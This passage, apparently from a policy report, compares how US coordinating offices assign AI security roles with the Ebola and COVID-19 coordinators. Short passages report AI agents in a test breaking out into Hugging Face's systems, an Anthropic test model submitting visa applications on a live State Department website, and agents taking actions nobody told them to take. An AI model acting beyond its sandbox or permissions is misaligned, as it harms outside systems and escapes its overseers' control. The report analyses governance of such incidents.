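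These laws give developers a reason to be careful, but mostly through penalties after the harm. That may work for a break-in whose costs a large company can easily pay. It works less well for a biological attack, where the damage could exceed the developer's total assets and no court could undo it. Penalties also depend on someone outside the company finding out. Hugging Face noticed the agents because they broke into its systems. If the agents had escaped their test environment but stayed within OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to call the FBI.

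## What can a coordinating office do, and how have such offices assigned AI roles?

A coordinating office assigns and tracks the work of agencies it does not command. How much it helps depends on its formal powers over them and on whether the agencies think the president will back it.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What the office can do | Example | What a reluctant agency can do |
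|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Call meetings and ask for information | The National Security Council's working-level committees | Send a junior official, or agree and then do nothing |
| Setting tasks with deadlines | Give each job to a named agency and report who is late | ONCD's plan for the 2023 cyber strategy | Miss the deadline, at some cost in embarrassment |
| Clearing documents | Hold up a text until it is satisfied | The White House's review of draft regulations | Appeal to the president |
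| Reviewing budgets | Declare a request inadequate before the president sees it | The drug policy office | Argue its case to the president's budget office |
| Settling disputes | Choose between two agencies' positions | The National Security Council's senior committees | Appeal to the president |
| Giving orders | Make the decision itself | The US Trade Representative, in trade talks | Very little, unless the president intervenes |

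A president can settle many disputes between agencies through committees alone. Congress created the National Security Council in 1947, and three levels of committees work below it. Policy coordination committees handle the detail, a Deputies Committee of second-ranking officials takes up their disagreements, and a Principals Committee of cabinet members takes up whatever the deputies cannot settle. The national security adviser chairs the Principals Committee but cannot give orders to cabinet secretaries. However, a department that refuses a compromise must defend its refusal to increasingly senior officials and finally to the president, so most disputes end before they get that far.

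A coordinating office with clearance power can stop an agency from acting. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews important draft regulations, and an agency generally cannot publish one until the review is over. This keeps agencies from contradicting each other, but it also adds an approval. In the earlier example of five agencies and one draft, approval took 70 days on average if any refusal sent the text back to everyone. Adding a coordinating office as a sixth approver that behaves like the others raises the average to about 93 days. The office can more than make up for that delay if it also persuades everyone to let approvals stand, so that only the objectors reread the text. The average then falls to about 31 days.

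The Office of National Drug Control Policy, which Congress created in 1988, has unusual power over other agencies' drug budgets. Agencies must show these budgets to its director before sending them to the president's budget office. A director who finds a request inadequate can refuse to certify it and state what would be enough, and the agency must include that in its submission. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget and asked for another $141 million. The president and Congress still decide how much to spend, so a refusal mainly forces them to confront a disagreement that the agency might have preferred to keep quiet.

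The US Trade Representative is the strongest of these offices because Congress gave it work that another department used to do. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) recounts that the State Department led trade talks through the 1950s. Congress thought foreign policy had too much influence on trade, so in 1962 it created a special trade negotiator in the president's office. By the end of the 1970s, Congress had given the office "primary responsibility" for trade policy. The office consults other departments but runs negotiations itself, and it can impose some tariffs, subject to the president's direction.

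There is a case against letting a coordinating staff carry out policy. In the 1980s, members of the National Security Council staff secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. The commission President Reagan appointed to investigate recommended that the staff stay out of operations. A staff that carries out a policy will find it hard to judge whether the policy is working, and Congress has less oversight of White House advisers than of departments.

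### The Office of the National Cyber Director

ONCD has mostly the weaker powers in the table. The White House had a single cybersecurity coordinator until the first Trump administration abolished the post in 2018. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, recommended creating an office by statute, and Congress created ONCD in 2021. Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island congressman who championed it, wanted a director with "policy and budgetary authority to reach across government".

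The law provided less than that. It makes the director the president's principal adviser on cyber policy and lets the director review agencies' cyber budgets. But if an agency's budget does not fit the national strategy, the director can only advise the agency of this and has no equivalent of the drug policy office's certificate. The law also gives the director no control over military, intelligence or law enforcement operations. When the office was new, John Costello and Mark Montgomery warned that the law gave the director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". They expected the director's influence to depend on being close to the president and having the president's confidence.

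The best evidence in ONCD's favor is its record on deadlines. In July 2023 it published a plan that split the national cyber strategy into 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a due date. By May 2024, by ONCD's own count, agencies had completed 33 of the 36 initiatives then due. That is a good rate for an office with no power to give orders, even though many of the initiatives only required an agency to publish something. The Government Accountability Office complained that the plan had no good measures of whether the work made anyone safer and no full estimate of its cost.

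Frazier doubted that ONCD was leading on AI. Press reports credited Treasury Secretary Bessent, rather than Cairncross, with the push for an order on AI security. Neither man had advance notice when Trump called off the May signing. Cairncross had told the Senate that he lacked a technical background in cyber, but Chris Inglis, the office's first director, endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin. The president's budget would keep ONCD's staff at 85 full-time employees but cut its funding by $3 million.

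Trump signed the order on June 2, the same day Frazier's article described it as shelved. The order gave Cairncross a say in every major task, and ONCD hosted the August meeting with AI companies, so the office had a larger role over the summer than in the spring. But its statute gave it no power to overrule Treasury or Commerce, with which it shared the lead.

By November, Costello and Montgomery's warning seemed to have been borne out. The White House fired Cairncross after a string of technology outages, according to sources cited in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the successor. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will also run ONCD until the Senate confirms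 Davies. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a "leadership vacuum". The statute still made some difference, because only Congress can abolish ONCD, whereas in 2018 the White House could abolish the cyber coordinator's post by itself, but a president can easily leave the office with a part-time head.

### NSM-25: testing divided by subject

On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, the first full assignment of AI security roles. The memorandum, published as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), divided the testing of frontier models by type of danger and by whether the test needed classified information. The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was to run most of the unclassified tests.

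| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA | February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department | February 21, 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan them; Energy to run a pilot | Plan by May 22, 2025; pilot by July 21, 2025 |
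| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | No agency named | None |

Two rules connected the agencies' work. Every agency had to share its test results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. Companies therefore knew whom to contact, which Executive Order 14409 later left open. The division of work was weakest on hacking, because two agencies tested for the same danger and their roles differed only in the classification of the tests. That boundary was at the center of the 2026 dispute over model testing. The memorandum also didn't assign anyone to run classified tests of models that act on their own, the danger behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

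Biden directed the chief AI officers of 11 bodies to form an AI National Security Coordination Group within 45 days. The officers from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to co-chair it. The other members were to come from State, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, the budget office, the CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies. Commerce was not a founding member, although its institute had the largest role in testing. The group was to "consider ways to harmonize" policies on the AI that security agencies use, but it could not require its members to do anything.

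Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so only its earliest tasks fell due during his administration. Tasks with 90-day deadlines fell due two days after Trump's inauguration. Testing still began well. Under the memorandum, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release within 180 days. By December 2024 it had published such tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had started one of those tests before Biden signed. The coordination group's joint report was due in October 2025, but there is no public sign of it.

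Much of this division of roles survived the change of president. Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept most of the renamed institute's testing role in the instructions he gave it in June 2025, but he could not assign work to NSA or the Energy Department.

### TRAINS: a task force without orders

The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up TRAINS, its joint testing body, four weeks after NSM-25. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chairs it, and the first members included the Pentagon's AI office and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. The members were to develop new tests, carry out joint risk assessments, and attack models to find their weaknesses.

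TRAINS has only the first power in the table. A unit inside a Commerce Department agency cannot make NSA lend it an expert. Yet the task force kept growing under a new administration, which suggests that agencies found it useful. An agency gives up no authority by sending a specialist, who gets access to models and to colleagues from other fields. The results are harder to judge, because TRAINS does not appear to have published a joint assessment under its own name. It also could not settle the 2026 dispute over who should lead the testing, since several of the rivals were its members.

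NIST described TRAINS as carrying out the approach directed by NSM-25, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. The task force depends on its members' goodwill, so it can continue without a directive, but agencies now have one less reason to send people.

### David Sacks and the AI Action Plan

Before taking office in January 2025, Trump chose David Sacks, a technology investor, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. No statute created the job, and the Senate did not have to confirm Sacks. He was a typical White House czar, with no agency, few staff and good access to the president.

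Sacks's main product was the AI Action Plan, which a January 2025 order gave him, the science adviser and the national security adviser 180 days to write. They published it on July 23, 2025, one day late. It recommended more than 90 actions to federal agencies, including that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that had the relevant expertise. The White House had therefore decided on paper who should lead this work nine months before Mythos. But most of the plan's recommendations had no deadlines, and anyone could propose a different arrangement without Sacks's agreement, as the national cyber director's office and others did after Mythos.

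Sacks had left the post by May 2026, when he helped persuade Trump to call off the signing of the order on AI security. According to Frazier, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating with the government on testing, and that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. The serving national cyber director did not know the signing was in doubt. A ranking of formal powers cannot account for this kind of informal influence, which can be quick but is something agencies cannot plan around.

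### NSPM-11: tasks without a coordinating group

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25. Trump signed it on June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409. It assigns tasks to named officials, with deadlines of September 3 or October 3, but creates no new coordinating group.

The memorandum directed the Department of War to update its rules on autonomous weapons. The science adviser and the budget director were to plan secure computing facilities, including a range for testing AI. NSA, the Department of War and the intelligence director were to write a joint strategy on AI risks and basic security practices. They were also to write standard methods for testing the AI that security agencies use. The memorandum is a presidential instruction, so it binds these officials in a way that the Action Plan did not. It also requires agencies,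 as far as the law allows, to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year.

White House offices coordinate this work mainly by clearing documents. The science adviser, the budget director, the national security adviser and the national cyber director review the joint strategy before publication. The science adviser and the cyber director also review the testing methods. The memorandum sets out no procedure for disagreements among these reviewers. It tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable", although several of them approach the same few companies.

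The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, which had the largest testing role under NSM-25. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief AI officer, wrote that Biden had routed testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump was bringing it in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, disagreed and saw "more continuity than change". Horowitz seems closer to right about testing, because NSM-25 had already left each agency to evaluate the systems it planned to use for national security. The institute's job was to test models for dangers to the public, and Executive Order 14409, rather than NSPM-11, reassigned part of that job.

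Both of NSPM-11's deadlines have passed, but there is little public evidence of whether agencies met them. Some of the products are classified or may never be public, so the lack of evidence does not mean the agencies were late. But it makes it hard for Congress to tell whether the memorandum worked any better than the one it replaced.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the newest arrangement, an AI task force, on social media on October 4, 2026, a few days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence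 director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started the 120-day clock. The period ends on February 12, 2027.

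Its first case arose before that meeting. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, none of the applications went through and the department's systems were never compromised. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported its leaders' warning that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

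No federal law lets the task force require such reports, but its leaders can put pressure on companies through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can investigate deceptive claims about safety, and Michael's department is a large customer. A company that ignored the warning would risk trouble with both, and it would remember what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. The task force may therefore get reports without a statute, though companies cannot know in advance what counts as late or what the penalty would be.

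At the October 15 meeting, the leaders divided the work. Michael was to design the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". The president's outside science advisers were to study AI risk. Clayton said the meeting had also set up protocols and committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The White House said the leaders did not discuss new laws or rules.

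The next day CAISSI, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and one practice is to notify the government. The agencies must have started writing it well before the task force's first meeting. It is the most concrete product of the period, yet CISA, one of its three authors, has no announced place on the task force. Agencies with a shared technical problem and clear expertise could evidently work together without a new body above them. However, companies now had conflicting guidance on notification, which was voluntary under the guide but compulsory according to a separate warning.

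By early December, 51 of the task force's 120 days had passed. It had discussed how to get critical infrastructure sectors to report AI-powered attacks, but there was no public sign that Michael's reporting system was in use. The task force's progress is hard to judge before the report is due. In the meantime, Cairncross, one of the accord group's two leaders, was fired, and the other leader, Clayton, took over his office.

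### An intelligence chief in charge

Much of the best information about AI threats is secret, and the director of national intelligence sees more of it than almost anyone, which is a strong argument for Clayton's appointment. A coordinator from a civilian agency might have to ask for the evidence on Chinese model theft that Clayton receives as part of the job. NSPM-11 also gave the intelligence director a share in several of its main tasks. Nguyen supported the new task force in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* and thought the United States should lead in identifying new AI threats, which is close to what intelligence agencies already do.

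The director's ordinary job is also mostly coordination. Congress created the post in 2004 to bring the intelligence agencies together, but left most of them inside other departments, above all the Pentagon. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy program, says lawmakers bargained away the director's power over all the agencies' budgets. Robert Gates, President Bush's first choice for director, turned the job down partly for this reason. The director has to learn to get results from agencies that answer to someone else. But experience with intelligence agencies may not carry over to the Commerce Department or the banks, and the post's weak design makes it a doubtful model.

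Clayton's own background may matter more than the office. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, so he knows how to regulate companies. But he was new to intelligence, and his confirmation hearing as director was in July 2026, less than three months before Trump added AI to his duties.

The main objection is that an intelligence chief now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta pointed out. Intelligence agencies mostly focus on foreign countries, and the law limits what they can collect about Americans. A company may hesitate to report an embarrassing accident to an official whose agencies would like to use its models for spying. Secrecy is another problem, because hospitals and power companies need warnings they can read without a security clearance. CISA exists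 to give them such warnings, and its absence from the task force is one reason Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, questioned whether the group had the right partners.

An intelligence chief could still serve as coordinator for 120 days, when the job is to collect evidence and propose who should do what. An intelligence chief is a weaker choice for the permanent role, because many of the decisions ahead concern companies' legal duties and the safety of products sold to the public.

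Clayton's workload is now a more immediate problem. With ONCD he has three jobs, some of which were meant to check each other. Under NSPM-11, the intelligence director helps write the joint AI security strategy and the testing methods, and the national cyber director reviews both before publication. If either document is still unfinished, Clayton could be reviewing his own work.

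## Did coordinators speed the response to Ebola and COVID-19?

Partway through both epidemics, a president put one person above the agencies, much as Trump did for AI in October 2026. Much of what coordinators usually get credit for happened before they were appointed, so they cannot have caused it.

### Ebola before the coordinator

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, nearly all in West Africa. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent its first team on March 31, 2014. In May the White House asked an office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to coordinate the American effort. The epidemic seemed to be fading when new cases fell to 75 that month, but they reached 723 in July, according to *Report of the Independent Panel* (Independent Panel on the HHS Ebola Response, 2016).

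In late July the agencies argued over who should lead. CDC knew Ebola but had little money or experience for large operations abroad. The disaster office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had the experience but knew little about the disease. CDC proposed sharing the lead, but the disaster office insisted on a single leader. Konyndyk (2019), who was the disaster office's director, writes in *Struggling with Scale* that the talks "sucked up time but yielded limited progress".

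Gayle Smith, a senior official on the National Security Council staff, broke the deadlock in a conference call. USAID would lead in the field, with CDC's team leader in Liberia as deputy. Widner writes in *Responding to Global Health Crises* that the joint team deployed in the first days of August, about five months after the first reported cases. Smith, who already worked in the White House, had therefore settled the main dispute over roles more than two months before Obama appointed a coordinator.

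But the two agencies understood the deal differently. USAID's office thought CDC staff in the field now worked under its team leader, while CDC thought they still reported to headquarters in Atlanta. The agencies worked in parallel through August without a common strategy. At the end of the month, the two directors drafted a one-page strategy in the back of an embassy car in Liberia.

In September the president's attention brought money and troops, but it also created problems. Cabinet members in the Situation Room discussed how to staff individual treatment units. CDC had projected up to 1.4 million cases by January unless the response grew. In CDC's model, isolating patients was the solution, so officials concentrated on adding beds. The model left out safe burials and public outreach because there were no data on their effects. More central control can slow a response if senior officials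 take over decisions that field staff understand better.

### What Ron Klain changed

On September 30, CDC confirmed the first Ebola case diagnosed in the United States, in Dallas, and two nurses then caught the disease from the patient. On October 17, Obama named Ron Klain as coordinator. Klain, a lawyer, had been chief of staff to two vice presidents and had no medical background. PBS News Hour reported that the appointment was partly meant to "ease mounting public anxiety". In its announcement, the White House (2014) repeated Obama's view that the danger of a serious outbreak at home was "extraordinarily low".

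| Date in 2014 | US action | Can the coordinator take credit? |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | CDC's first team goes to Guinea | No |
| August 4–5 | USAID sends a team to lead in the field | No |
| September 16 | Obama announces 3,000 troops for Liberia | No |
| October 11 | Airports start to screen arrivals from the affected countries | No |
| October 17 | Obama names Klain | |
| October 20 | CDC issues stricter advice on protective equipment | Hardly. The nurses' infections prompted it |
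| October 21–27 | Arrivals must use five airports, and health officials monitor them for 21 days | Partly |
| November | The White House asks Congress for $6.18 billion | Largely |
| December 2 | HHS designates 35 hospitals as treatment centers | Probably in part |

Konyndyk gives Klain most credit for the decision on travelers. Agencies had discussed it for months without taking it to the president, and Klain took it to him within days. However, the government announced the main measures on October 21 and 22, and Klain started work on October 22. He may have pushed for a decision before then, but the agencies had probably already done much of the planning.

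Klain also changed who came to meetings. The National Security Council usually invited people of equal rank from each agency, whether or not they knew the subject. Klain met regularly with the people who made the operational decisions, so a cabinet secretary might sit next to a bureau chief. This left the cabinet free to work on larger questions. Konyndyk writes that agencies trusted Klain because he did not take sides or second-guess their experts.

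The November emergency budget request tied each agency's money to its assigned role in the Ebola response. In September, USAID and CDC were short of funds, but the Pentagon had unspent war money, and Congress let it move $750 million to Ebola. The White House then pressed agencies to give the military any job it could pay for, including managing the treatment units it was building. USAID could do that job faster and at half the cost, but moving it back took weeks. Klain finished the November request and presented it to Congress, which approved $5.4 billion in December. But USAID's administrator had already started to fix the funding problem by spending the new fiscal year's regular budget on Ebola, at the risk that Congress would not replace it.

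Klain had few formal powers. A White House official told reporters that Klain would report to the homeland security adviser and the national security adviser, according to Illinois Public Media's *White House Appoints An Ebola 'Czar'*. Konyndyk nonetheless says Klain had direct access to the president. Even that access did not give him influence over everyone. New York and New Jersey ordered stricter quarantines than CDC advised in the week Klain started. The federal personnel office never waived its hiring rules for the response, even though HHS asked repeatedly and the White House supported the request.

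Some roles also remained unsettled. The Department of Defense's *Homeland Security Council (HSC) Meeting on Ebola Response* (2014), a briefing for a November 18 meeting, shows that the Pentagon was still seeking agreement that its medical facilities should be a last resort. In another briefing that month, the Department of Defense (2014) told its officials to find out whether France would lead if Mali needed a larger international response.

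Ebola cases in Liberia, where the American effort was concentrated, began to fall in late September, before Klain was appointed in October and before most of the American-built beds opened. New cases in the three worst-hit countries fell from 6,987 in October to 3,359 in November, but the earlier decline in Liberia makes this weak evidence that Klain turned the epidemic around. Konyndyk calls the work of the affected countries' own governments and communities the foundation of the success.

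### How good is the evidence on Klain?

The independent panel, which interviewed more than 200 people, concluded that the appointment "ensured" that agencies' efforts were coordinated. The panel's main task was to review HHS, and it did not estimate how much time the appointment saved. It found that HHS already had pandemic plans and an office with legal authority to coordinate domestic emergencies, but did not make full use of either. The secretary's office took over coordination instead, while some parts of the department followed the old plans, so outside partners had to deal with several HHS offices at once. Some of the delay that a coordinator was meant to fix therefore arose because HHS did not follow its existing arrangements.

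The National Security Council's own lessons-learned memo on Ebola drew on 26 departments and agencies and made 21 findings and recommendations. Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote it, described the process in an article republished by Majalla. He worked under Susan Rice, the national security adviser, and Klain, who thus helped oversee a review of a response he had coordinated. The memo was finished in 2016 but became public only in 2020, when the New York Times published it. A former Bush aide who had worked on the public review of Hurricane Katrina called the czar ineffective in The Daily Signal and wrote that Obama should have ordered a similar public review of Ebola.

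Konyndyk was also an insider, but he had some reason to play down Klain's part, because the international response that USAID led was in fairly good shape by October. That makes his praise for Klain's domestic work more believable. According to Konyndyk, Klain found on arriving that domestic capabilities listed in official records as developed after the 2001 anthrax attacks did not exist in practice.

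Konyndyk also compares Klain's small office with the mission the United Nations created for Ebola in September 2014. The UN had to set up the mission during the emergency and used the command structure of a peacekeeping force. Konyndyk judged this approach slow and cumbersome. The comparison favors a coordinator with few staff and strong political backing over a new organization, though the UN also had a harder job because it had to satisfy many governments.

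A coordinator can settle agencies' roles in one crisis without leaving rules for the next. Klain left in February 2015, and USAID OIG's *Lessons From USAID’s Ebola Response Highlight the Need for a Public Health* (January 2018) was still urging USAID to adopt a policy framework for public health emergencies.

### COVID-19: three leaders in 50 days

In 2019 HHS led Crimson Contagion, a large simulation of a flu pandemic. A draft report that October warned that participants were unclear about federal agencies' roles. The COVID-19 pandemic began three months later, and leadership of the federal response changed hands twice in 50 days.

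| Date in 2020 | Who led | Main actions under that leader |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Health Secretary Alex Azar, chair of a White House task force | Public health emergency and limits on entry from China (January 31) |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence, joined by Deborah Birx as coordinator | Laboratories may use their own tests (February 29); national emergency (March 13); advice to stay at home (March 16) |
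| March 19 | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for operations; Pence's task force for policy | First government-sponsored flight of medical supplies from Asia (March 29) |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its testing rules three days after Trump put Pence in charge, but laboratories had asked for a change before his appointment. CDC's test kits had proved faulty in early February, and on February 24 state and local public health laboratories asked the FDA to let them use their own tests. The FDA commissioner was not on Azar's original task force and joined only on March 2, after the agency had changed the rules. Including the FDA in January might have brought the problem to senior officials sooner, but it would not have fixed the kits.

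It is just as hard to credit Pence with the measures of mid-March. Deaths in Italy were mounting and the virus was spreading fast in New York, so any leader would have faced pressure to act. Birx pressed for the stay-at-home advice, which is perhaps the strongest evidence of a coordinator's influence in this period.

FEMA had resources that HHS lacked, including regional offices, a national operations center and long experience of moving supplies. Trump's emergency declaration under the Stafford Act, the disaster law, also gave it money. But FEMA took charge of the response 58 days after the government announced the first confirmed US case, and it had to learn how a public health operation worked while running one. In June it began to hand the work back to HHS.

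The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found confusion over roles at several points, first within HHS. On January 29, 2020, the day the White House announced the task force, Americans evacuated from Wuhan landed at an air base in California. Three parts of HHS disagreed over whether the operation was a repatriation, which determined whose plan applied, and it was unclear who was in charge. GAO concluded that the resulting problems put the evacuees, federal staff and nearby communities at risk. In September 2020, GAO recommended that HHS and FEMA write down who was responsible for medical supplies during the handover. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, disagreed, pointing to work they had already done. In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal programs, partly because of unclear roles.

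These findings show that changing the lead did not remove the confusion, and that each handover created new boundaries to define. They do not show how many days of delay the confusion caused. The worst early delay was in testing, and its causes were mainly technical and regulatory.

### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Its leaders were Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientific adviser, who had been a head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, and General Gustave Perna, the chief operating officer, who had run the Army's supply command. They started with almost $10 billion and could sign contracts using the Pentagon's contracting staff, whereas a coordinator such as Klain had to persuade agencies to spend their own money.

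The FDA authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 210 days after the announcement. Vaccines had usually taken years.

Earlier research explains much of this. By 2017, researchers working on a related coronavirus had learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best provokes immunity. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it on March 16, 60 days before Trump announced the program.

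The best evidence against giving the program all the credit is the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first that the FDA authorized. Pfizer took no federal money for development. In July it signed a $1.95 billion contract to sell 100 million doses, but the government would pay only if the vaccine succeeded. The contract reduced Pfizer's risk by guaranteeing a buyer, but the company would probably have finished its trial at about the same time without it. Britain, which had its own program, authorized the same vaccine nine days before the FDA did.

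Money mattered more for Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market. Federal funds paid for its large trial and let it begin production before the results were in, whereas companies normally wait for good results before spending heavily on factories. The government would have lost the money if the vaccine had failed, but because it worked, doses were ready when the FDA authorized it. HHS had made its first large award to Moderna in April, a month before the program began, so this approach did not depend on the new leaders either.

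Coordination helped most with manufacturing. GAO reported in February 2021 that the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, that the State Department sped up visas for technicians who had to install foreign equipment, and that the Pentagon lent 16 people to work in quality control at two plants. The government also used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' orders ahead of other customers'. A vaccine company could not have arranged these things alone. Pfizer, which had limited its involvement with the government, asked for the same help with supplies later in 2020.

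The science made a vaccine possible in 2020, and the money and coordination probably did more to increase the number of doses than to speed up the first one. No one can divide the months saved among science, money and coordination, because the program applied the last two together.

Warp Speed was much slower at getting people vaccinated. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. States, pharmacies and hospitals gave the injections, and Perna could not command them. Congress did not approve large sums for the states' work until December 21. The program moved faster when it controlled the money and contracts than when it relied on others, which is when a coordinator would normally be expected to help.

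### The 2021 coordinator and the UK inquiry

President Biden created the post of COVID-19 response coordinator on taking office in January 2021 and gave it to Jeffrey Zients, a business executive and former budget official. Daily vaccinations rose from about 1 million to more than 3 million by April. Zients's team opened federal vaccination sites and supplied pharmacies directly, but production was also rising under contracts Warp Speed had signed, so the increase does not measure what the coordinator achieved.

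Britain went into the pandemic with a "lead government department" for each type of emergency, and the health department led on pandemics. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK COVID-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing this model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect all of society at once. It found that the health department had prepared mainly for flu and for treating the sick. Lockdowns, closed schools and support for businesses fell to other departments, and nobody had made sure that those departments were ready. The inquiry recommended making the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, responsible for preparing for whole-system emergencies, and creating an independent statutory body to check the work.

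In its January 2025 reply, the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should take a stronger lead on whole-system emergencies but kept lead departments because they have the expertise and working relationships in their own fields. The reply does not solve the problem of a department that has the expertise but cannot make other departments prepare.

The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, described a "toxic and chaotic" culture around the prime minister during the crisis and concluded that all four UK governments had acted too late. The inquiry's first recommendation may still be right, since preparing for an emergency is different from managing one, but moving responsibility to the center will not speed up decisions if the people there are slow to make them.

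### The White House pandemic office

Most coordinating bodies for epidemics have been short-lived.

| Body | Legal basis | Active | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola coordinator | Presidential appointment | October 2014 to February 2015 | The epidemic was receding |
| Health security directorate, National Security Council | Presidential decision | After the Ebola epidemic to May 2018 | A new national security adviser |
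| COVID-19 task force | Presidential appointment | January 2020 to January 2021 | A new president |
| COVID-19 response coordinator | Executive order | January 2021 to June 2023 | The emergency was over |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Act of Congress | Mid-2023 to June 2025; again from July 2026 | Staff left and nobody replaced them |

Unlike a crisis post, which can reasonably close when the crisis ends, a preparedness office is most useful before an emergency, when few people miss it. The health security directorate grew out of the Ebola response. The 2016 memo had warned officials to plan for an epidemic "an order of magnitude or two more difficult" than Ebola. Obama's team put a career civil servant, Elizabeth Cameron, in charge of the directorate to help it survive the change of president. John Bolton closed it in his first month as national security adviser,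 less than two years before COVID-19 appeared. Tim Morrison, who took over much of its work in a merged directorate, argued in 2020 that the merger had made the staff more effective. According to The Daily Signal, Obama had also closed a White House bioterrorism office after becoming president in 2009, so neither party has a consistent record.

Congress tried to make the next office last by writing it into law in December 2022. The office took over the work of the White House COVID-19 and mpox teams, according to HSToday. Goodman reports in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* that the office also held regular meetings until January 20, 2025, where agencies shared their bird flu plans.

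NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office peaked at 15 employees in 2024, while an article in Think Global Health by one of the office's former leaders gives more than 20. The second Trump administration inherited six employees, and all had left by the end of June 2025. The two accounts also disagree about Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who resigned that summer. NOTUS reports that he had been appointed to lead the office, but the former leader writes that he held a post only at the National Security Council. The disagreement over whether the office had a head suggests that it was doing little.

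The law required the office to exist, but Congress could not make the president fill it. The law did make the office easier to revive, because the administration didn't need a new one to put Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, in charge in July 2026, during several outbreaks. Brenner was the only health official on the staff. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its policy councils were jointly handling pandemic preparedness with the agencies.

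It is hard to tell how much harm the office's year without staff did. Former officials, who have an interest in the office's survival, blame the lack of staff for at least one delay. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later the rules were unfinished, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible in the White House kept changing. The subject is also contentious, so the rules might have been late even with better staffing. The office's playbook for outbreaks went to the National Security Council in 2025, and American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, has filed records requests to find out which plans the government now follows.

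By December 1, 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. It is unclear whether she will continue to run the pandemic office.

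## What did Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon spill show about who is in charge?

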